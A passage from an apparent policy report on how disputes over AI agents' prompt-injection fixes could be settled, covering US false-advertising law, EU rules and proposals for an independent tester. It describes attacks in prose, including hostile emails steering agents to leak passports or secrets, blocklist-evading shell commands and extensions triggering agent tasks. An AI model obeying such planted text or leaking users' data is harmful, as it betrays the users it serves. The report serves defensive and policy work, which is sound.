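The judges used an earlier case about a guide to nutritional supplements to separate fact from opinion. The guide's five-star ratings were opinions because somebody had to choose what to measure, but its medal was a statement of fact because a manufacturer either met the two published conditions or didn't. By that reasoning, "Tarn's filter is poor" is an opinion, while "the agent tried to forward the passport in three of ten attempts" is a statement of fact.

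A finder who publishes precise results is therefore more exposed to this kind of claim than one who only complains in general terms. But precise results are easier to defend, since Tarn would have to prove them false and Brandt would have the logs. The riskiest statement is a factual one without published evidence. Brave made such a statement when it said that Comet was still vulnerable. Nothing suggests that it was false, but Brave would have had to produce its tests if Perplexity had sued.

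A true statement can also break the law if it is likely to mislead. Suppose Brandt's employer wrote that Tarn's agent "still obeys strangers' emails" and didn't mention that the confirmation box had stopped every message. Customers might conclude that their passports were leaking, and Tarn would have a reasonable complaint.

An honest mistake can still violate the Lanham Act, because none of the five elements requires that the speaker knew the statement was false. A finder who misreads a log has to rely on the Act's other limits, mainly the requirement that the statement be advertising. Enigma's separate claim under New York law, for interference with its business, requires malice or dishonest, unfair or improper means.

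That limit should protect a university researcher with nothing to sell, but whether it protects a security firm is less clear. In June 2024, a trial judge in the Northern District of California let *Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc.* go ahead. Law professor Eric Goldman quotes the judge's reasoning in his critical commentary, *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*. The judge called it a "close question" whether the labels were advertising. He gave weight to the claims that they appeared during a free trial, next to an "Upgrade Now" button, and that Malwarebytes had a financial motive for them. He also cited a related case in which a court had treated self-promoting blog posts as advertising.

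Many finders publish this way, including Zenity and Brave, which promoted their own products alongside their findings about Comet. They could easily move the sales pitch to another page, which would make their findings look less like advertising. A bounty programme's safe harbour may not help, since it mainly protects testing a product, not later statements about it. Goldman also notes that only competitors may be able to sue. If so, Perplexity could sue Brave more easily than Tarn could sue Brandt's employer, because Brandt's employer sells filters, not agents.

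The dissenting judge, Patrick Bumatay, thought that "threat" and "malicious" describe a spectrum, and that the ruling would discourage security companies from giving honest warnings. Goldman predicts that most of them will stop flagging each other's products, even when the warning is deserved. This concern is serious for labels that depend on judgement and less so for attacks that others can repeat, but even a finder with good evidence may be unable to afford the lawsuit. Malwarebytes twice persuaded the trial judge to dismiss the case, but it was still in court nearly eight years after Enigma first sued. By then no court had examined whether Enigma's programs were malicious.

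The Lanham Act also covers what companies claim about their own products. If a vendor advertised a fix that didn't work and a competitor lost customers as a result, the competitor could in principle sue without waiting for the FTC. It would have to prove the loss, and a spokesperson's reply to a journalist might not count as advertising.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of them apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report flaws that attackers are already using began on 11 September 2026. A first warning is due within 24 hours, according to the law firm Jones Day's briefing *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and the Act sets two more deadlines.

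| Deadline | What the manufacturer must report |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of it | General information about the product, the flaw and the attack, any corrective measures taken, and what users can do |
| 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | A final report, including details of the fix |

Each report goes to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under Article 14 of the Act, the manufacturer must also inform affected users. If it is slow, the CSIRT may inform them itself. No bounty platform has promised to do anything similar.

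The final deadline runs from when a fix is available, and nobody has to show first that it works. The manufacturer describes its own repair, much as it would when closing a bounty report, but the description is dated and goes to a public authority. If attackers then got around the fix, the manufacturer would presumably have to report again, and the authority could compare the two accounts.

The bigger limitation is that few disputed fixes would trigger a report. The Act requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, as quoted by ComplexDiscovery, a news site on law and technology. Brandt's test wouldn't count, nor would the demonstrations by Brave, Zenity, LayerX and Radware. The rule is meant for exploitation like the attacks on Ray.

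The duty also depends on what the manufacturer knows. *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that companies don't have to search their older products for exploited flaws. A vendor that never examines its hosted agent's logs may therefore never learn of anything it would have to report.

From December 2027, the Act's first annex will also require manufacturers to fix flaws without delay, test their products regularly, and publish information about a flaw once they have released an update for it. The last duty would address the lack of public advisories after Guan's reports.

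National market surveillance authorities will enforce these rules. Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the EU's general regulation on market surveillance also applies. Together, the two laws let an authority demand technical documents and data, obtain a product under a false identity, and take it apart. The authority can order the manufacturer to correct a fault, and can restrict or withdraw a product that still breaks the rules. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

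An authority with these powers could demand Tarn's test records, open a test account and repeat Brandt's attack. But it wouldn't have to do so whenever a finder disputed a fix, and the Act doesn't specify how many failed attacks would be enough to show that a fix works. The Act's own enforcement chapter and fines are also scheduled to start only in December 2027, fifteen months after the reporting duty.

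According to Addleshaw Goddard, the reporting duty covers products already on sale by then, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them, but most other duties apply to those products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. Vendors of AI agents replace the underlying model every few months, so whether these other duties apply to an agent already on sale will largely depend on whether a new model counts as a substantial modification.

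### How far the Act covers hosted agents

The Act applies to a software or hardware product "and its remote data processing solutions". Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) distinguishes this from merely providing a service remotely. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, a remote part counts if the product would stop working without it.

Comet and Claude for Chrome are programs that people install, so the Act appears to cover them and the servers they depend on. An agent that customers reach only through a website looks more like a service. ChatGPT is available both ways, so on a literal reading, the Act could cover an OpenAI server when it answers someone using the Mac app but not when the same server answers someone using a browser.

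The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance in July 2026, partly to settle questions like this. The guidance isn't binding, but authorities are expected to follow it, according to Jones Day. The uncertainty matters most in cases like ShadowLeak, where outsiders had no code to inspect and would have benefited most from an authority that could demand records.

The Act may also change before its main duties begin. The EU's legal database already marks it as amended, although the consolidated text listed as current is still dated 20 November 2024, the original publication date.

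### A go-between under NIS2

Article 12 of NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive adopted in 2022, requires each member state to name one of its response teams as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. If the finder or the vendor asks, the coordinator acts as a trusted intermediary between them. It can find and contact the companies affected, help the finder, and negotiate a publication date. Finders can ask to remain anonymous. The article covers services as well as products, so it applies even if an agent runs on the vendor's servers.

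Such a team could have prevented part of the quarrel between SquareX and Perplexity by making sure Perplexity received SquareX's report and could open it. It could also have helped LayerX reach the three vendors that never replied about BioShocking.

Article 12 has the coordinator bring the two sides together but gives it no power to decide whether a fix works. If Tarn insisted that the March flaw was closed, the coordinator could pass on Brandt's new email and propose a publication date, but it couldn't order a retest or see Tarn's logs. The quality of the service may also vary by country, because each had to put the directive into its own law and several missed the October 2024 deadline.

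### Too slow for the dispute, useful afterwards

Perplexity and Zenity took 21 days to go from a failed patch to one Zenity accepted. A body that settled such disputes would have to work at about that speed, see the vendor's records, and know how to attack an agent whose behaviour varies. None of the bodies described here clearly does all three.

A response team could start within days but can't compel the vendor to do anything. The FTC and the courts can demand evidence, but they have taken years to resolve technically simpler questions. In *Enigma*, the majority wrote that "judges are not experts in the cybersecurity field", so a trial would largely be a contest between expert witnesses. Europe's market surveillance authorities will have the most suitable powers, but many will have little experience of prompt injection. They could ask for help from a government laboratory that already tests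 agents.

The law is better suited to punishing false statements later, but the prospect of punishment could still influence what vendors and finders say now. If a vendor expects a regulator to read its internal emails, it has a reason to write "we blocked the reported email" when that is all it did. Finders also have a reason to record every attempt if they expect to defend a blog post in court.

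That threat works only if the evidence lasts as long as the case. The FTC could check old copies of Java years later because they were still on people's computers. By the time a court reached Brandt's complaint, the disputed version of Tarn's agent might no longer exist.

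## Proposals for an independent arbiter

Researchers have proposed ways to settle a dispute like Brandt's more quickly than a lawsuit would, including a panel that could overrule the vendor. Several existing organisations could do part of an arbiter's work, though none does all of it now.

### A panel above the vendor

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) make the fullest proposal in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. They argue that a vendor should not have sole authority to recognise a flaw, especially when nobody else can verify it. Under their scheme, the vendor publishes an extended model card, a document that states the purpose and limits of the whole system. A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside this description, so the term covers biased answers as well as security holes.

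A finder submits examples of the behaviour and argues that they contradict the card. The vendor can reject the report because the examples don't support the argument, because the card excludes the problem, or because the examples are statistically unrepresentative. The finder can appeal any rejection to a panel of independent adjudicators. The panel can ask the vendor for confidential data, and the panel and vendor decide together whether the finder may see it. Tarn could then show its logs to the panel without giving them to Brandt, whose employer sells filters.

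The weak point is that the vendor writes the card. In one of Cattell and colleagues' sample entries, a language model has no protections and prompt injections are out of scope. If Tarn copied that entry, Brandt would probably lose the appeal. A "common use" clause partly addresses this by bringing widespread uses into scope even if the vendor never listed them. Reading strangers' email would surely count as a common use of an email agent.

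The panel also rules mainly on whether a flaw exists, and much less on whether a fix works. After accepting a report, the system would keep the finder's examples and rerun them from time to time, because an old flaw can return in a new model. These tests would detect if Brandt's March email worked again, but would not cover the black-text version unless Brandt submitted that too. Cattell and colleagues suggest that experts already recruited for AI audits could sit on the panel, but they set no deadline for its rulings and don't say who would pay.

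They planned to try the scheme, with independent experts settling disputes, at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants produced 200 reports over two days on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The judges came from OLMo's own safety programme, and volunteers helped participants make their case. The event therefore tested most of the proposal, but not the panel's independence.

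It still produced useful lessons. The judges compared each report to a small scientific paper in need of review, and managed the workload by doing quick checks first and sending most reports back at that stage. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't mislead the judges by showing only the failures. But the judges changed the rules partway through. On the first day they introduced $50 prizes for single striking examples, then stopped awarding them for jailbreaks because people could mass-produce jailbreaks. One participant found both the original rule and the later change frustrating, though he eventually won $2,350. In a dispute between two companies, changing the rules like that would probably discredit the result.

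While handling the reports, the judges also found that OLMo's safety filter was set more permissively than they expected. When it detected a harmful request, it only prompted the model to refuse and did not block the answer. If a vendor's own staff can be wrong about which system people are testing, an arbiter should check the configuration before starting.

Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false, and the judges changed the model card to rule out that use. This was reasonable for a research model. But Tarn could claim to have fixed Brandt's flaw the same way, by declaring that its agent isn't meant for email from strangers. An arbiter should treat such a change as a warning to customers and record the flaw as unfixed.

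### Getting the report to the right people

Some of the same researchers have since studied the more modest problem of how AI flaws are reported. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that three accepted anonymous reports and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most asked only for the model's name to identify it. Developers also need to know the version and how the finder accessed it, and a dispute about a fix can easily depend on those details.

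The reporting system FLARE-AI has six required fields and can send one report to many developers, coordinators and databases. SquareX could have used it to send its report to a coordinator as well as to Perplexity. The coordinator would then have had a dated copy, which matters because FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon and Meta, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and published an update on it in February 2026. Neither FLARE-AI nor a sharing agreement makes anyone responsible for deciding who is right.

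### CERT/CC: a warning without the vendor

CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, can at least act when a vendor does not respond. Its *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes a flaw in a framework for building agents that can run commands on a computer. MS-Agent checked each command against a list of forbidden patterns, but an attacker could word a command so that it matched none of them. Hostile text in a document could therefore lead the agent to run the attacker's code.

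CERT/CC notified the maker, ModelScope, on 15 January 2026 and published its warning 46 days later, on 2 March, without a patch or statement from the company. It advised users to give the agent only trusted material and as few privileges as possible. CERT/CC also issued the CVE record itself, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026), so the flaw was catalogued despite ModelScope's silence.

This was simpler than judging between Tarn and Brandt, because there was no fix to dispute and CERT/CC could point to the faulty function in the code. Its note doesn't describe any test by its own staff. With a hosted agent, CERT/CC would have to rely on what each side chose to send, unless the vendor gave it access.

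CERT/CC has the advantage of not depending on vendors for money, since CISA sponsors it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded centres, including the Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors of advanced models' hacking abilities. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they have no stake in a developer's result. The proposal concerns classified government tests, but the same argument applies to disputed fixes. However, the centres depend on the government, which might matter if the government used or promoted the disputed agent.

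### Government laboratories with inside access

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has already found flaws in a commercial agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent that July. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. Its staff found two flaws in ordinary software that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and this worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

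OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day, but it is the only source for that figure, and its post doesn't mention a retest. Radware waited 81 days for a fix to its second attack on ChatGPT. CAISI may have benefited from a direct line to OpenAI's engineers, and the flaws it found may have been easier to fix. An arbiter who ruled on CAISI's first analysis alone would have wrongly dismissed both flaws.

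OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deeper access. From May 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met roughly every week. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, showed AISI its monitoring models' reasoning, switched off selected protections and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

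A tester would need much of this access to judge a disputed fix, and OpenAI's cooperation makes it hard for a large vendor to call it impractical. But the two sides were working together to improve a product. A tester that needs the vendor's goodwill for its next project has some reason to avoid embarrassing it. The access was also voluntary, and OpenAI's post mentions no right for AISI or CAISI to publish findings over its objections.

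CAISI's position has since weakened. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says that the centre, now called CAISSI, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Whatever effect the White House arrangement has on its independence, the centre can't tell Tarn's customers whether to reconnect their email unless it publishes its research.

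### Private auditors

Private firms could also check vendors' claims, as accountants check company accounts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The next gives auditors more confidential information and a wider view of the company. The top two aren't yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception.

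These audits would examine whole companies, which is far more than Brandt's dispute requires. A tester who plants a fake passport scan and watches for it to arrive at an outside address doesn't have to take much on trust. Some of the proposed safeguards would be useful even in a small test. Auditors would disclose financial relationships, observe a waiting period when moving to or from an AI company, and use standard terms that stop vendors from shopping for a lenient firm. They would also state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions change, which suits a product that changes as often as an AI agent.

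Brundage also co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI plans pilots but does not want to do audits itself, and expects accounting firms, testing companies or start-ups to do them. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides most of the money, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have offered free use of their models. Free access helps research, but an arbiter would have to disclose such an offer in a dispute involving the company that made it.

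Kahn reports that corporate customers, insurers or investors might push AI companies to hire auditors. The company under audit might still choose and pay the auditor, so Brundage and colleagues want other payment models explored urgently.

### How the candidates compare

| Who decides | Access | Independence | Funding | Speed | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Public product, plus any downloadable code | Often a competitor or a seller of security products | Employer or bounties | Brave retested within a day | Yes, but bounty rules or lawsuits may deter it |
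| Vendor | Everything | None | Product sales | From a day to several months | Yes, and it selects the evidence |
| CNA | Everything if it is the vendor, otherwise mostly documents | Often none | Usually its own organisation | Days under the policy; 134 days for MITRE's curl ruling | Yes, through the CVE record |
| Bounty platform | The report and sometimes a test account | Vendors are its customers | Vendors | Days for triage, no fixed limit for a dispute | Usually needs the vendor's consent |
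| Press | Public product, plus any downloadable code | No stake in the product, but wants readers | Readers and advertisers | About a week for The Hacker News | Yes |
| CERT/CC | What the two sides provide | No reliance on vendors' money | US government | 46 days for MS-Agent | Yes, without the vendor's consent |
| CAISI, now CAISSI | Inside access by agreement | Government body, with concerns about White House influence | $10 million a year | No published time for a ruling | Has stopped publishing |
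| UK AISI | Deep inside access by agreement | Government body that needs vendors' cooperation | About eight times CAISI's budget | Roughly weekly meetings | Unclear if the vendor objects |
| Private auditor | Set by contract | Depends on who chooses and pays | Vendors, insurers or customers | Untested for disputed fixes | Set by contract |

The organisations with the best access depend on the vendor's agreement, while those that publish most freely usually work from outside the vendor. It would therefore make sense for one body to receive disputes and publish results, and for another to run the tests.

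### A procedure for disputed fixes

The procedure below combines these proposals with lessons from earlier disputes. Nobody has tried it as a whole. Its 21-day deadline matches the time Perplexity and Zenity needed to replace Comet's failed patch.

| By day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The finder or vendor sends a notice of dispute to a coordinator, such as CERT/CC |
| 3 | Both sides declare their interests, the coordinator accepts or rejects the notice, and the vendor freezes the disputed version or arranges access |
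| 5 | Both sides accept a tester and agree on the test |
| 15 | The tester finishes |
| 18 | Both sides point out factual errors |
| 21 | The coordinator publishes the finding |
| 31 | A panel decides any appeal |

The notice would quote the vendor's claim, identify the version and include a log of every attempt, including failures. To weed out frivolous disputes, the coordinator would try the attack before involving anyone else. If Brandt's email works three times in ten, nine attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. An attack that succeeds less often would need stronger evidence from the finder, such as server logs showing that a planted secret had arrived. Charging a fee would also discourage weak notices, but it would deter independent researchers more than security firms. It would be better to move people who repeatedly file baseless notices to the back of the queue.

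Declared interests would include competing products, bounties, bets on the vendor's share price and the tester's dealings with either side. These interests wouldn't disqualify the finder, but the coordinator would publish them with the result.

Tarn could keep improving the agent its customers use while one version stays frozen for testing. It would keep an isolated copy of that version with made-up data, or let the tester work on its premises. The tester should also run some attacks from an ordinary customer account, in case the frozen copy has better protection than the real product.

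To choose the tester, the coordinator could name five qualified candidates, let each side reject two, and pick at random from whoever remained. This would give both sides a say without letting either choose a sympathetic tester. Testers who wanted repeat work might still favor large vendors, because a large vendor may face dozens of disputes and most finders only one. A common fund should therefore pay testers the same amount whatever they find.

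AVERI's budget is about $464,000 per staff member per year. At that rate, a dispute that took three people two weeks would cost roughly $54,000, before computing and the coordinator's own time, and CAISI's entire annual budget would cover fewer than 190 disputes. A $54,000 bill is small for a major AI company but prohibitive for a lone researcher, so making the loser pay would deter many valid complaints. An annual charge on large vendors would be fairer, but someone would have to persuade or compel them to pay it, and small open-source projects would need an exemption.

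The two sides would then agree on the number of attempts, how much the attacker would know and the pass mark before testing began. If they couldn't agree by day 5, the tester would decide, since otherwise either side could stall. Brandt could contribute new attacks, but the tester would run and log them.

The arbiter would rule separately on the demonstrated attack, the wider class of attack and the harm. In Brandt's case, the arbiter might find that the March email no longer worked, that strangers could still steer the agent, and that no passport scan got out in 300 attempts. Both sides would get some of what they wanted, and customers would learn which claim the evidence supported.

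The coordinator would publish the finding with the version, date, number of attempts and advice for users, and link it to any CVE record. It would withhold the text of any attack that still worked. The text could still leak, since every additional person who handles it could expose it. Even specialist laboratories have had trouble containing their tests. OpenAI reports that during an evaluation of its models at AISI in July 2026, attack code ended up on a server on the public internet, though the setup didn't work. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. Another testing partner, Irregular, reported a separate incident the next day. Disputed attacks should therefore stay on an isolated system, and the tester should tell the vendor immediately if one gets out.

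Either side could appeal once, on the grounds that the tester had made a factual error, hidden a conflict of interest or departed from the agreed test. A panel like the one Cattell and colleagues proposed could hear the appeal. The finding would stay public during the appeal, with a note saying it was being contested, so a vendor couldn't use the process to hide it. A new attack would require a separate notice.

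If a vendor refused to take part, the tester would use ordinary accounts and the coordinator would say that the vendor had declined. Testing from outside gives only weak evidence that a fix works, so a vendor with a sound fix would have a reason to take part. A vendor with a poor fix might still refuse, and could suspend the tester's accounts. Corporate customers and insurers could make participation a condition of their contracts, and European authorities may eventually be able to demand records from some vendors.

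### Claude for Chrome under this procedure

Manifold could have sent a notice on 7 July 2026, when it found that the disputed code in version 1.0.80 hadn't changed since May. The finding would then have been due on 28 July, four weeks before Anthropic released the extension to all its paid plans.

Anyone could keep a copy of the extension, so Anthropic wouldn't have had to freeze much. The model behind it runs on Anthropic's servers, so the tester would still have needed an account and a record of which model answered. The tester could have read the code, as The Hacker News did, then used a script to press the button in both permission modes. A made-up message in a test inbox would have shown whether Claude read the user's email.

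On the public evidence, the result would probably have been mixed. LayerX's original demonstration sent Claude free-form commands, and that route no longer worked. Other extensions could still start Claude's tasks, so the wider class of attack remained possible. Anthropic's fixed list of tasks and its approval requests had reduced the harm, but in "Act without asking" mode Claude could still read the user's email on an attacker's command.

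Anthropic could have quoted the first of those results accurately, and Manifold the second. Customers would have known that the attack worked and had official advice to keep approvals on, though the procedure wouldn't have forced Anthropic to write a patch. The finding would have lapsed on 26 August, when the general release changed how approvals work, and someone would have had to test the new version.

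### ChatGPT's connectors under this procedure

Resolving the ChatGPT dispute would have required much more help from the vendor. In September 2025, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reported the first repair. Radware reported its bypass eight days later. If Radware had also filed a notice that day, the arbiter's finding would have been due on 17 October, 60 days before OpenAI's next fix.

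OpenAI would have had to keep a copy of the system with its August link rule and let the tester see that rule and the agent's traces under a confidentiality agreement. The tester would have tried Radware's old and new emails on an inbox full of made-up login codes, then written variants that neither company had seen and repeated the test in OpenAI's desktop and phone apps.

Radware accepts that its original emails had stopped working. Its later attack suggests that the tester would also have found that strangers' emails could still direct the agent and that short secrets could still leak. The coordinator could have advised people to disconnect sensitive inboxes without explaining how the attack worked. Attackers would still have learned from that warning that the agent was vulnerable, but without it customers had no reason to protect themselves.

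The December fix would be a better test of inside access, because ChatGPT may still be able to spell out a secret by choosing among public web pages. A tester could try this from outside without OpenAI's cooperation. But to get a strong result in its favour, OpenAI would have to let the tester examine the rule and how the system enforces it.
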